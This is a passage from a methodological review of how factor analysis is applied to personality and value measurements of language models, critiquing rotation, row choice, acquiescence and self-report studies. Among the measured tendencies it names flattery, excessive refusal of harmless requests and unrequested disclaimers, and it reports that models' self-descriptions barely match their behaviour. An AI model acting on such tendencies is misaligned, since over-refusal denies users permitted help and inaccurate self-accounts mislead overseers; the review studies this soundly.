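The loadings may also differ between language models. Answers to a question about disclaimers could reflect caution in one developer's models and a formatting habit in another's. *How to improve the regression factor score predictor* (2025) cites work in which estimated scores correlated considerably less with the factor when respondents had different loadings and the analysis ignored this. Giving each respondent separate loadings would add still more unknowns.

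Adding items helps least for a general factor that sits above several narrower ones, because its indicators are the narrower factors rather than the items. Suppose five factors each load .6 on a general factor. Even if a researcher knew every language model's exact position on all five, ρ² for the general factor would be only .74, and two valid sets of general scores could correlate as low as .48.

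## What must vary for a factor to describe a language model?

A factor summarises differences between the rows of a table. Each row is a person in studies of people, but in studies of language models it can be a model, a persona (a character that the prompt asks a model to play) or one of many sets of answers sampled from the same model. A factor means something different in each case, so studies with different rows can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

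### Three kinds of rows

| Rows | Where the differences come from | What a factor describes |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training data, size, developer | How models differ from each other |
| Personas given to one model | Mostly the descriptions in the prompt | How the model portrays differences between people |
| Repeated samples from one model | Random choice of words, earlier answers in the same conversation | How one model's answers fluctuate |

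The large first component that Plisiecki and colleagues found describes how 50 models differ, but it does not show that any one of them varies along the same dimension from one conversation to the next. A caution factor found among personas played by GPT-4 would not show whether GPT-4 is more cautious than Claude. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, note that researchers have not agreed on the right unit of analysis and argue that each study should justify its choice.

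If each row of data is a repeated sample from the same model, and the model answers each question in a fresh conversation, no answer can influence another. The expected correlations between questions are therefore zero, whatever the model is like, and there is no factor to find. Correlations can arise only if the model answers several questions in one conversation, or if something else changes from row to row, such as the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is).

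Answering many items in one conversation can create correlations between them. Contreras cites work in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. If this drift is stronger in some conversations than in others, it will make otherwise unrelated items correlate.

### Between models and within one

Psychologists face the same problem with people. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck) describes two research traditions, one that studies how a person functions and one that studies how people differ. The two often use similar statistical models, but results from one rarely transfer to the other. *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (Molenaar and Campbell) bases this conclusion on the ergodic theorems of mathematics. Roughly, a structure found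 between individuals also holds within each of them if they all follow the same statistical process and that process does not change over time.

A language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt easily meets the second condition, as long as every conversation starts fresh. The first condition is the obstacle, because if all models followed the same process, they would have the same averages, and there would be no lasting differences between them for a trait to describe.

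In this invented example, three models each answer a question three times. Each cell gives the number of sentences that warn, followed by the number that explain.

| Model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

Warning and explaining correlate 1.00 across the three models' averages but −1.00 within each model. The negative correlation may arise because each model writes answers of a fixed length, so a longer warning leaves less room for explanation. Treating all nine answers as separate rows gives a correlation of .80, which matches neither the correlation between models nor the one within them.

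The averages suggest a "thoroughness" dimension that raises both behaviours. But thoroughness does not vary within a model. Model B, for example, always writes ten sentences, so thoroughness cannot explain why one of its answers contains more warnings than another. Rotation can't reconcile the pattern across models with the pattern within a model, because each has only one dimension and the two dimensions are perpendicular. A developer who prompts model B to warn more may therefore get shorter explanations, even though models that warn more also explain more.

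Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people can support claims about how people differ, but is not evidence that the same factor operates inside each person. The Big Five could be an excellent summary of human differences even if nobody's own behaviour varied along five dimensions.

### Four hundred answers from one model

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, treated each model as a population and each sampled set of answers as a respondent. They gave 365 people and three OpenAI models two questionnaires: the HEXACO-60, with ten items for each of six traits, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They varied the temperature at random between sets. After exclusions, they had 399 sets of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and 401 from GPT-4 Turbo.

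GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait items had too little in common to justify it. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory factor model produced factor correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are impossible, and reached no solution for GPT-4. It did not fit the human answers well either, with a CFI of .75.

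Exploratory analyses suggested seven factors for people and for GPT-4, and five for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The human factors largely followed the theory. In both models, however, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, for which agreement counts against the trait. This probably reflects a habit of answering, because when a set of answers leans towards agreement, all the reverse-scored items shift together. Fixing the temperature did not produce more sensible factors.

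The design is poorly suited to finding lasting traits. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to the items on sadistic cruelty in all 401 sets. This refusal to endorse cruelty is as stable as a trait could be, but it cannot appear as a factor because the answers never vary. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if a model resembles a population, since nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual.

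### Personas as respondents

Personas supply the variance that repeated samples often lack. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) made the most elaborate attempt at this in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, repeating the 2004 study of English adjectives that supported the HEXACO model. They replaced its 310 human participants with 310 agents, each GPT-4 playing a character from a short biography. GPT-4 also wrote the biographies, with occupations matched to the census of England and Wales. Each agent rated itself on about 1,700 adjectives.

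With six factors, the agents' solution explained 19.7% of the variance, close to the 20.2% in the original. Three factors resembled the negative poles of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness. Emotionality and conscientiousness did not appear clearly until there were seven factors. Mercer and colleagues preferred a ten-factor solution, in which eight factors resembled HEXACO traits or parts of them. Emotionality split into three factors, concerning gender, sentimentality and anxiety.

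Mercer and colleagues chose ten factors because that solution had the highest average Cronbach's alpha (.73), whereas three factors in the six-factor solution had negative alphas. This choice is open to question because alpha easily turns negative when a scale adds up opposites, such as "messy" and "neat", without reversing one of them. The low alphas may therefore come from the scoring rather than a lack of structure.

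The studies also used different rotations, varimax in the 2004 study and promax in the study by Mercer and colleagues. The original authors reported that oblique rotations of the human data gave very similar results, but this may not be true for the agents. The total variance explained is comparable across the two studies, but differences between individual factors could partly reflect the different rotations. Mercer and colleagues compared the factors by their highest-loading adjectives and the meanings of those adjectives, and neither comparison removes the effect of rotation.

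A second set of agents showed how much the factors depend on the characters. In this set, GPT-4 had given the characters mostly professional occupations and mild faults, such as poor time management. For 44 adjectives, every agent gave the same answer, compared with seven adjectives in the main set, and no honesty factor emerged. When Mercer and colleagues kept GPT-4 but changed the instructions to produce worse faults, honesty was often the first factor.

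They also gave the main set of biographies to other models, which answered a HEXACO questionnaire in character. Ignoring sign, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers correlated .75 on average with the scores from GPT-4's adjective ratings, compared with .77 for GPT-4's own questionnaire answers. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, reached only .22. If the differences between rows had been specific to GPT-4, replacing it with Claude should have lowered the correlation more. The differences come mainly from the biographies and from knowledge that capable models share about what such characters are like.

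Personas based on descriptions of people can therefore test whether a model has learned which human characteristics go together. How well a model does depends on what the descriptions contain. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-4 two kinds of persona. With 150 personas made of a few everyday statements, most Big Five loadings were comparable to human ones, except those for neuroticism. With 1,000 demographic profiles of real survey respondents, the confirmatory factor model failed. Demographic facts predict personality only weakly, so alone they give a model little basis for a coherent profile.

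### Does an unfamiliar structure mean that the traits are absent?

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews such studies and concludes that the factors in models' answers bear little resemblance to human ones. Peereboom and colleagues go further and suggest that the traits may not exist in language models. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, though weaker than it looks. The second conclusion does not follow from the first.

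One weakness is comparing factors without first aligning them. In the earlier four-item example, an analysis of people could return helpfulness and caution while an analysis of personas returned elaboration and reserve, even if both used varimax and the correlations between the items were identical.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) compared factor solutions largely by eye. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with 100 short personas, extracted five components and applied varimax. People's answers to this questionnaire form five clear blocks of loadings, but the models' answers did not. Because the human answers have simple structure, identical correlations would have produced the same blocks. The models' correlations must therefore differ from the human ones, but comparing loadings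 by eye does not show by how much. A strong tendency to agree could take up one of the five components and tilt the others, while most of the human factor space remained.

Researchers should therefore apply target rotation towards the human loadings before judging whether a model's factors match the human ones, preferably with an extra factor to capture the tendency to agree with items. They also need a baseline for the resulting congruence, because with 60 items and five uncorrelated factors, even two sets of random loadings would reach an average of about .25 after such a rotation.

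Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, show how much a baseline matters. They asked 37 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to answer as 100 real Lithuanian employees, and compared the factors with those from 263 employees. On a work engagement questionnaire the average congruence was .86, but shuffling the items still gave .76, and ten models did no better than chance. On a work performance questionnaire the average was slightly lower, at .83, but shuffling gave only .37, and all 30 models with a usable solution beat chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė paired the factors without rotating the axes, so these figures may understate how much of the factor space is shared.

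Confirmatory models can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether traits are present. They usually restrict each item to a single factor, which often makes the fit poor for people too. For the full five-factor model, Sühr and colleagues report a poor CFI both for GPT-4 (between .53 and .58) and for people (.71), who had answered a different Big Five questionnaire. Nearly duplicate items, items without variance and small samples can prevent a solution. Impossible factor correlations often mean that two factors nearly coincide, which would be a real difference from people, but the answers would still have structure.

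A model's answers can fail the confirmatory test and still have recognisable factors. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), five models each simulated up to 1,000 students answering a 44-item questionnaire about motivation and study habits. Neither of the two structures known from human studies fitted any model's answers well. But exploratory factor analysis of the answers from Gemini 2 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separated test anxiety from a broad factor of engagement with learning, and the reverse-worded items loaded sensibly. The broad factor merged three scales, two of which some human studies also combine.

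More convincing evidence of a difference comes from comparisons that need no rotation:

- Without personas, the models that Sühr and colleagues tested tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. After recoding, their average scores on positively and negatively worded items differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, while the average difference for people was close to zero.
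- In the study by Peereboom and colleagues, honesty-humility correlated between −.33 and −.57 with the four dark traits in people, but about +.41 with all four in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such uniform figures suggest a single answering style.
- Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the correlation matrices directly. The real answers of the 100 employees whom the models imitated matched the full human matrix with a similarity of .92. The best model reached .81, about the same as a statistical simulation fitted to the other 163 employees.

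These results show that models' answers correlate with each other differently from people's, and often vary too much along a single good-versus-bad dimension. This is a good reason not to interpret a model's score on a human questionnaire as if it were a person's. Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. It holds when two respondents with the same position on a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

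But a failure of invariance could mean that the questionnaire measures the trait badly in models, or that models have different traits. In their 2025 position paper, Sühr and colleagues write that "we cannot prove that LLMs lack personality" and recommend new tests designed for models. Persona studies are especially weak evidence that models lack personality, because they ask the model to express someone else's tendencies instead of any it has.

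### Related models and short tables

Using different models as rows avoids these problems, since the factors then describe differences between models. But many models are not independent observations, because they share a base model with others. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few pre-trained ones.

A simple calculation shows the cost. Suppose a study has n models in families of c members each, and that relatives correlate ρ₁ on one item and ρ₂ on another. If the two items are in fact unrelated, their correlation in the sample varies by chance as much as it would with

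n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

independent models. For 80 models in ten families of eight, this is 29 if relatives correlate .5 on both items and 15 if they correlate .8. Standard parallel analysis ignores the problem, because the rows of its random tables are independent. It therefore underestimates the eigenvalues that chance can produce and may keep too many factors. An analyst could instead generate random tables with the same family structure, or leave out whole families to see whether the factors survive, as Contreras did with developers.

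There are few unrelated models compared with the number of items researchers can give them. With 25 models and 240 items, there are 28,680 pairs of items, and about 1,400 of these would correlate beyond ±.40 by chance. The correlation matrix would have at most 24 eigenvalues above zero, so at least 216 of its 240 dimensions would have no variance, whatever the models were like. Asking each model every question 30 times and entering each round as a row would turn 25 rows into 750, but it would add no models and would mix variation between models with variation within them. Researchers can test whether a factor extends beyond the models in the table only by adding more independently trained models, and few organisations train large models from scratch.

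## Which personality factors have been found in language models?

Three studies from 2026 use different models as rows. They report one, five and six dimensions, and hardly any of the names match.

| | Plisiecki and colleagues | Contreras | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 50 | 25 | 80 |
| Data | Answers to 45 human questionnaires | Answers to 240 statements about typical model behaviour | 79 features of recorded agent runs |
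| Axes | Principal components, unrotated | Oblimin (correlated factors) | Varimax (uncorrelated factors) |
| Dimensions interpreted | 1 | 5 | 2 for actions, 4 for language |
| Variance explained | 47.1% of questionnaire scores | 31.2% of answers | 78% and 71% of features |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured, and some from where they drew the axes.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

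Plisiecki and colleagues asked each model about 1,400 questions, one per request, from 45 questionnaires on subjects ranging from personality and anxiety to religion and inner speech. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score, based on its first factor or component, and then ran a PCA on the scores.

The first step makes a general dimension more likely to appear. HEXACO measures six traits in people, but its score here is only the first component of its 100 items, which captures 28.9% of their variance. If the same habit of answering is the largest source of differences in every questionnaire, each score will mostly measure that habit, and the 45 scores will correlate strongly. The 47.1% is therefore a share of the variance in the scores, not in the answers. A questionnaire's first component explains as much of the variance in its items as any single dimension can, so a general dimension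 can explain at most about 29% for HEXACO and about 30% for the study's main Big Five questionnaire.

To find out what the component means, three psychology students rated 289 items without seeing any model's answers. Their ratings included how far agreeing with an item attributes an inner life to the respondent and how favourably it portrays the respondent. In a joint regression, items about inner life correlated more positively with the component (β = .23), and socially desirable items correlated more negatively (β = −.41). A typical item at the high end says that emotions feel overwhelming when one is upset, so agreeing with it both claims an experience and makes a poor impression.

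The component could be one trait or a mixture of two. If readiness to claim experiences and socially desirable answering are separate, uncorrelated factors, and the students' ratings roughly approximate the items' loadings on them, the component would lie about 60° from the experience axis and 30° from the undesirable end of the desirability axis (tan 60° ≈ .41/.23). "Undesirable answering" would then be the better name, although the study emphasises experience.

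Rotating the first two components, which together explain 59.1% of the variance, might separate the two tendencies, but only if the second component contains what the first leaves out. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret only the first, and repeating their regression for the second would be an easy check. Items about admirable feelings would also help, because if the tendencies are separate, some models should claim to feel a friend's pain but deny being overwhelmed by their own emotions.

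The first component could also reflect a tendency to pick high numbers. The researchers asked the models to answer again as a typical human, and the models disagreed with each other much less. They then built a second score that gives more weight to items on which disagreement fell most, and it correlated .86 with the first component. They take this as support for the experience interpretation, but the second score is a weighted average of raw answers with no items reversed, so a model that tends to pick high numbers gets a high score whatever the questions are about.

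The signs of some items are also puzzling. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. Several of them describe feelings, such as being hurt by criticism, and one would expect these to correlate positively. The questionnaire usually runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"), so a high number means disagreement. If the models saw that form and nobody reversed their answers, these items entered the regression with the wrong sign, and the weights of .23 and −.41 are off by an unknown amount. The 47.1% would not change, because reversing a whole questionnaire doesn't affect the eigenvalues.

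### Five factors from statements about model behaviour

Contreras wrote 20 statements for each of 12 suspected tendencies, including flattery, excessive refusal and hedging. The statements describe what a model tends to do, without words like "feel". After an oblimin rotation, Contreras kept the 100 statements that loaded at least .40 on one factor and below .30 on the rest.

| Factor | Items | What raises a model's score | Example |
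|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Disagreeing | Follows instructions exactly, even when another approach seems better |
| Deference | 26 | Disagreeing | Matches the length of a response to the question |
| Guardedness | 16 | Agreeing | Would rather refuse a harmless request than fulfil a harmful one |
| Boldness | 10 | Agreeing | Takes creative risks |
| Verbosity | 19 | Mostly agreeing | Adds disclaimers that nobody asked for |

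The third column matters more than the factor names. Contreras worded about half of the statements for each tendency in the opposite direction, the standard protection against respondents who agree with everything. But the factors mix statements from different tendencies among the 12, and this balance was lost. A model scores high on responsiveness by rejecting all 29 statements, including one that it follows instructions exactly and one that it treats them as a starting point. It scores high on boldness by agreeing both that it states things without qualification and that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

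Deference has a related problem because most of its statements are flattering, such as those about acknowledging errors directly or giving balanced assessments. All 25 models agree with these statements on average, and agreement lowers the score, so deference scores run only from 1.01 to 1.98 on a five-point scale. A higher score largely reflects weaker agreement with flattering self-descriptions.

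A general tendency to agree would lower responsiveness and deference scores and raise guardedness and boldness scores. The three largest correlations between the models' scores have the signs this tendency would produce: −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, −.64 between deference and guardedness, and .43 between responsiveness and deference. The other seven are at most .28 in size, so agreement can't be the whole explanation. But it might explain why deference and guardedness scores correlate −.64 when the corresponding oblimin factors are almost uncorrelated (.09). The deference score adds up disagreement with 26 items and the guardedness score adds up agreement with 16, which would magnify the effect of even a weak tendency to agree.

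Contreras checked for such a habit and found gaps of at most 0.22 points between a factor's positively and negatively loading items. This check probably misses the problem, since it counts raw answers in the same direction for both groups.

An analyst could test the idea with another rotation, pointing one axis in the direction of agreement with everything and using the other four to describe content. If the five-dimensional space contains that direction, the new solution would fit exactly as well as the published one. Responsiveness might shrink a good deal or vanish, and a different set of statements would pass the .40 and .30 cutoffs. Those cutoffs select statements that lie close to the chosen axes, which is why the published 100-item questionnaire has simple structure.

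Contreras also concludes that the five factors are distinct from the Big Five, since none of the 25 correlations between the two sets is significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 25 models, this is weak evidence. The largest correlation, between boldness and extraversion, is .53, with a 95% confidence interval from about .17 to .76. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) warn that factors found from the bottom up can turn out to be known traits under new labels. That concern applies here, and a rotation could hide such a match, because a familiar trait might lie between two of the new axes. However, language models may not share the Big Five structure either. Dregger and colleagues cite work by Zierahn and coworkers on Big Five questionnaires adapted for language models, in which the items suited the models well but the answers still did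 not form five factors.

### Why do new runs of the same models not confirm the axes?

Contreras's main evidence for the five factors is that they replicated across separate analyses of the first 15 and last 15 rounds of answers, with congruences of at least .957.

Let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be the loadings from the two halves, and let T be any matrix that turns perpendicular axes. Write ‖A‖² for the sum of all the squared entries of a matrix A, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace, tr) of AAᵀ. Then

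‖Λ₁T − Λ₂T‖² = tr[(Λ₁ − Λ₂)TTᵀ(Λ₁ − Λ₂)ᵀ] = ‖Λ₁ − Λ₂‖²

Rotating both solutions in the same way does not change the total difference between them, so if one set of axes replicates, every rotation of it replicates equally well overall. Switching to oblique axes can make the difference somewhat larger or smaller, but nearly identical solutions stay close unless two of the new axes almost coincide. Replication is therefore no reason to prefer the published axes to the alternatives.

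High congruence was also almost inevitable, because both halves come from the same models, and those models' scores on each factor correlate at .965 or more between the halves. A further check on each model's average answers gave congruences of at least .990, but it also used the same models and the same rule.

The stable axes rule out the possibility that the statements form a circumplex, in which case small sampling differences could have led the two rotations to different axes. One orientation of the axes therefore fits the oblimin criterion clearly better than others, though this may be because of how Contreras wrote the statements.

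Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test because it changes which models are included. Apart from the low match without OpenAI's models, the lowest match for any factor was .806 without Anthropic's three models and .839 without Google's three. But Contreras rotated each refit onto the full solution, so a refit would still have matched well even if its own oblimin axes pointed in quite different directions within the factor space.

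### Six factors from what agents do

Zhao and colleagues studied records of agents' behaviour rather than self-reports. They used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label each of almost a million steps in agent runs with up to three behaviours, such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels, they computed how often each behaviour occurs, what tends to follow it and when in a run it happens. They also measured the language in the runs with LIWC-22, a word-counting program.

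The two functional factors are "planful" (stating what comes next at almost every step) and "deliberate" (analysing what has just happened before acting). Of the 31 functional features, ten measure how much a model plans: overall, early, midway, late, and after each of six kinds of step. Nine measure how much it reasons in much the same way. A model that plans at most steps will also plan often after evaluating, reflecting and deciding, so these 19 features are largely repeated measurements of two quantities. This helps to explain why varimax put one axis near each group of features.

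The published loadings imply that the share of planning and the share of reasoning in a model's behaviour correlate .74 across models. Axes drawn through these two features would be 38° apart, but varimax keeps its axes at 90°. The loadings also show that, before rotation, the first factor explained about 70% of the variance and the second about 8%. Varimax turned the factors by 41° to get the reported 43% and 35%. An analyst who had stopped before rotating would have reported one dominant factor of thinking before acting.

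The choice of rotation affects the study's main practical finding. Planfulness correlates .38 with task success and .42 with release date, and the researchers call it the only trait that both improves over time and helps agents succeed. The table shows the correlations after rotating the factors by 45°, assuming the scores are uncorrelated.

| | Planful | Deliberate | Thinking in general | Planning more than analysing | Joint R² |
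|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | .38 | .06 | .31 | .23 | .15 |
| Release date | .42 | −.24 | .13 | .47 | .23 |

On the new axes, both factors are positively associated with success; the first factor's association is (.38 + .06)/√2 = .31. Newer models are more planful and less deliberate than older ones on the original axes, but on the new axes they think about as much and spend more of that thinking on plans. Both sets of axes predict success and release date equally well.

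The choice of axes also changes how models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest planfulness score of the 78 models with published scores, at 1.98 standard deviations above average, but it is well below average on deliberation (−1.07). On the axis for thinking in general, it ranks 18th, and Kimi K2.7 Code, which is only slightly above average on planfulness, ranks first.

The linguistic factors are "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist". The features only partly support these names. "Talkative" reflects full sentences rather than long ones, and "responsible" reflects words such as "we", "you" and "please". The word "I" loads −.62 on responsible and .62 on energetic, so it lies halfway between two axes. The word "you" loads .71 and .60 on the same factors, respectively. If these two axes were turned by 45°, "I" would load .88 on one factor and zero on the other, while "you"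 would load −.08 and .93. The factors could then be called "talks about itself" and "addresses the user". This solution is less tidy over all 48 features by the varimax criterion, but it is about as natural.

Analysing actions and language separately also means that no factor can combine the two. But the published scores on deliberate and talkative correlate at about .60, so a joint analysis might well have produced a factor for models that reason at length in full sentences. Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and three Llama models, account for most of this correlation, and without them it falls to about .29. Even so, the correlation is a reason not to count the six factors as independent traits.

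To test stability, Zhao and colleagues left out each of the 12 types of task in turn and repeated the whole procedure, including the selection of features. Both functional factors reappeared every time, with congruences of at least .97. The researchers matched the factors without rotating them towards each other, so unlike Contreras's test, this one checks the specific axes that varimax produces. It shows that no single type of task creates the planful axis. The linguistic factors were less stable. Their number differed from four in half of the repetitions, and the congruence for the absolutist factor fell to .61 when the software engineering tasks were left out.

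But the models were much the same each time, and the rotation rule was always varimax. Leaving out all of a developer's models would be more informative. OpenAI supplies 18 of the 78 models, and they average about one standard deviation below the mean on planfulness. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides most of the reasoning of its commercial reasoning models, so any planning there would not appear in the record. That can't be the only reason, because GPT-4.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS models also score low.

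The labels are also a weakness. On 56 steps labelled by both GPT-OSS-120B and a person, agreement beyond chance was low (κ = .30, where 1 is perfect), and even lower for planning (.22) and reasoning (.14). GPT-OSS-120B found planning in twice as many steps as the person did. Random errors would average out over thousands of steps, but if the model systematically labelled a certain style of writing as planning, that bias would remain and could look like a trait.

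### Do models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour?

Contreras compared the five self-report scores with the models' behaviour. Each model responded five times to 20 everyday requests, 151 people rated a sample of the responses, and three language models rated all of them. The correlation between self-report and human ratings averaged .09, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18.

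Verbosity is the partial exception, at .40. Because the human ratings of verbosity are noisy, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached only about .56, so .40 is 71% of the possible maximum. But the interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicts how many words a model writes (.12). It predicts offers of further help somewhat better (.35).

A model's description of itself can differ greatly from how people rate its behaviour. Llama 4 Maverick describes itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded. The format of the question also affects the answers. When Contreras replaced the statements with short scenarios about the same 12 tendencies, the models' order was unrelated to their order on the statements (an average correlation of −.07).

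Other language models are a poor substitute for human raters here. Self-reported responsiveness correlates .53 with ratings by language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely significant (p = .04) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. A developer who validated the questionnaire only against automated ratings could still be badly misled.

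Rotation might explain part of the gap. Raters judged one sentence per factor, and Contreras wrote the sentences to fit the factors' names. For responsiveness, they judged whether the response addressed the user's specific situation, which is quite different from rejecting 29 assorted statements. A different direction in the self-report space might predict that rating better. Predicting each rating from all five scores together would give a result that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. With only 25 models, that result would need careful interpretation, because five useless predictors would explain 21% of the variance on average (5/24).

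This objection applies less to the evidence from Zhao and colleagues, who report the correlation of every behavioural factor with every self-reported Big Five trait. These correlations average .11 in absolute size. Their p-values imply that the comparison used about 65 models, and unrelated variables would average .10 in a sample that small. Even if all six factors were uncorrelated and each correlated .11 with a trait, rotation could raise the correlation to only √6 × .11 = .27. The pairs that ought to match are no more strongly correlated than the rest. Planful behaviour correlates .12 with self-reported conscientiousness, and energetic behaviour correlates .07 with extraversion.

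The two studies use different questionnaires, models and kinds of behaviour, and both find little connection between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Because they agree despite these differences, this is the best-supported result in this literature, and it hardly depends on the choice of axes. The result does not show that self-reports are always worthless, and questions about one concrete habit, such as adding disclaimers, may predict behaviour better than broad scales do.

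### Where the three sets of factors agree

Most of the factors have no counterpart in the other studies because those studies' data don't include the relevant behaviour. Contreras avoided statements about feelings, so claims of inner experience could not form a factor. Zhao and colleagues did not measure refusals, so guardedness could not appear in their results. Length could not appear either, because LIWC-22 measures words as percentages. Both questionnaire studies leave out planning over many steps.

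Where the behaviours do overlap, the studies can agree even when their factor names sound like different traits. Both find that friendly behaviours occur together. In Contreras's data, models that report using collaborative words like "let's" also tend to report building rapport and encouraging the user, and all three habits belong to the low end of a factor called deference. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, models that use "we" also tend to use polite words and words about helping others, and all of these load on the high end of a factor called responsible.

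The two questionnaire studies may also share a dimension. Plisiecki and colleagues find that models differ most in how readily they accept unflattering statements, and several of Contreras's factors look like mixtures of agreeing and self-praise. Both studies tested more than a dozen of the same models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick, and both teams have released their data. Anyone could therefore check whether models that score high on Plisiecki and colleagues' first component also agree with Contreras's contradictory statements.

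## Do language models' values have natural dimensions?

Researchers who study values in language models usually start from a theory of what structure to expect, while those who looked for traits had no agreed theory. In psychology, values are broad goals, such as security or achievement, that guide a person's choices across many situations. Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that human values form a circle, and several teams have since looked for this circle in language models.

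### What a circle can support

Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, and opposite values conflict. He groups them into four higher-order values: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

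Surveys from many countries support the order in which the theory arranges values around the circle, because people's ratings of neighbouring values tend to correlate more than their ratings of distant ones. The boundaries between values are partly conventional, because the theory treats the circle as continuous. Schwartz's 2012 revision divides it into 19 values, and *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 20.

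The main axes are conventional too. Researchers usually draw one from openness to conservation and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Rotating these axes by 45° gives two other contrasts, which Schwartz also uses: personal versus social concerns, and growth versus self-protection. If the ten values were evenly spaced around a perfect circle, the first two eigenvalues would be equal and the varimax criterion would have the same value at every angle, as in the four-item example.

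If a set of language models showed this circle, we could predict that models which put more weight on power than others do will put less on universalism. The circle would not establish that the models have four basic values, or that openness is a real dimension and growth only a blend. It describes how values vary together, not how strong they are, so a ruthless population and a kind one could both have it, and we could not use it to tell which values the models put first.

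Some of the opposition between values is also an effect of scoring. Researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating, since people use rating scales differently. After this step, ten scores with equal variances must have an average correlation of −1/9, whatever the respondents value. Negative correlations therefore support the theory only if they occur between the values it predicts to be opposed.

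### Five factors from 693 rows

A theory of human values may miss what matters in language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a value system from text that models had written. Ye and colleagues used language models to extract 1,183 values from this text and removed near-duplicates, which left 123. They then wrote one request for advice per value and gave the requests to 33 models, each under 21 different system prompts. Another model judged which values the answers supported. A PCA of the resulting 693 rows, one for each combination of model and system prompt, gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

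The system prompts probably shaped these factors. One was neutral, but the other 20 instructed the model to value something in particular, such as an exciting life or obedience to all laws, and nearly all of these values came from Schwartz's list. Like personas, such prompts create differences between rows that don't reflect differences between the 33 models. They could easily produce a contrast between risk-taking and rule-following by themselves. They are a less likely source of the rationality factor, since none of them called for rationality.

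Ye and colleagues also removed some values to obtain clear loadings and reliable scales. Removing values in this way makes simple structure more likely, as it does with questionnaires. The published loadings cover 92 values, of which 43 belong to social responsibility and only four to rationality. The paper does not name a rotation. Some factor names fit better than others. On the rule-following factor, the value "rule-following" loads only .45, while realism loads .71, and "conformity" belongs to the negative end of risk-taking.

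The team also scored the same 693 rows on Schwartz's ten values. The first two columns below show how each value correlates with risk-taking and rule-following. The last two show how it correlates with the difference and the sum of those two scores after standardising, assuming the two scores correlate at −.5.

| Schwartz value | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Rules minus risk | Rules plus risk |
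|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | −.78 | .62 | .81 | −.16 |
| Conformity | −.72 | .42 | .66 | −.29 |
| Tradition | −.57 | .36 | .54 | −.21 |
| Self-direction | .60 | −.36 | −.55 | .24 |
| Stimulation | .58 | −.20 | −.45 | .39 |

"Rules minus risk" is close to Schwartz's axis from openness to conservation, so that axis lies roughly in the plane of two of the five new factors, at an angle to both. Ye and colleagues argue that rationality is different because it correlates below .5 with every Schwartz value. But a factor can correlate modestly with each of ten values and still be a combination of them. Predicting rationality from all ten together would show whether it lies outside Schwartz's space.

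### Does the new system fit better?

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the five-factor system had a CFI of .68, compared with .56 for Schwartz's four higher-order values and .23 for his ten narrower ones. All three are far below the usual threshold of .95. The five-factor system had the worst RMSEA, at .12, compared with .10 and .11 for the other two.

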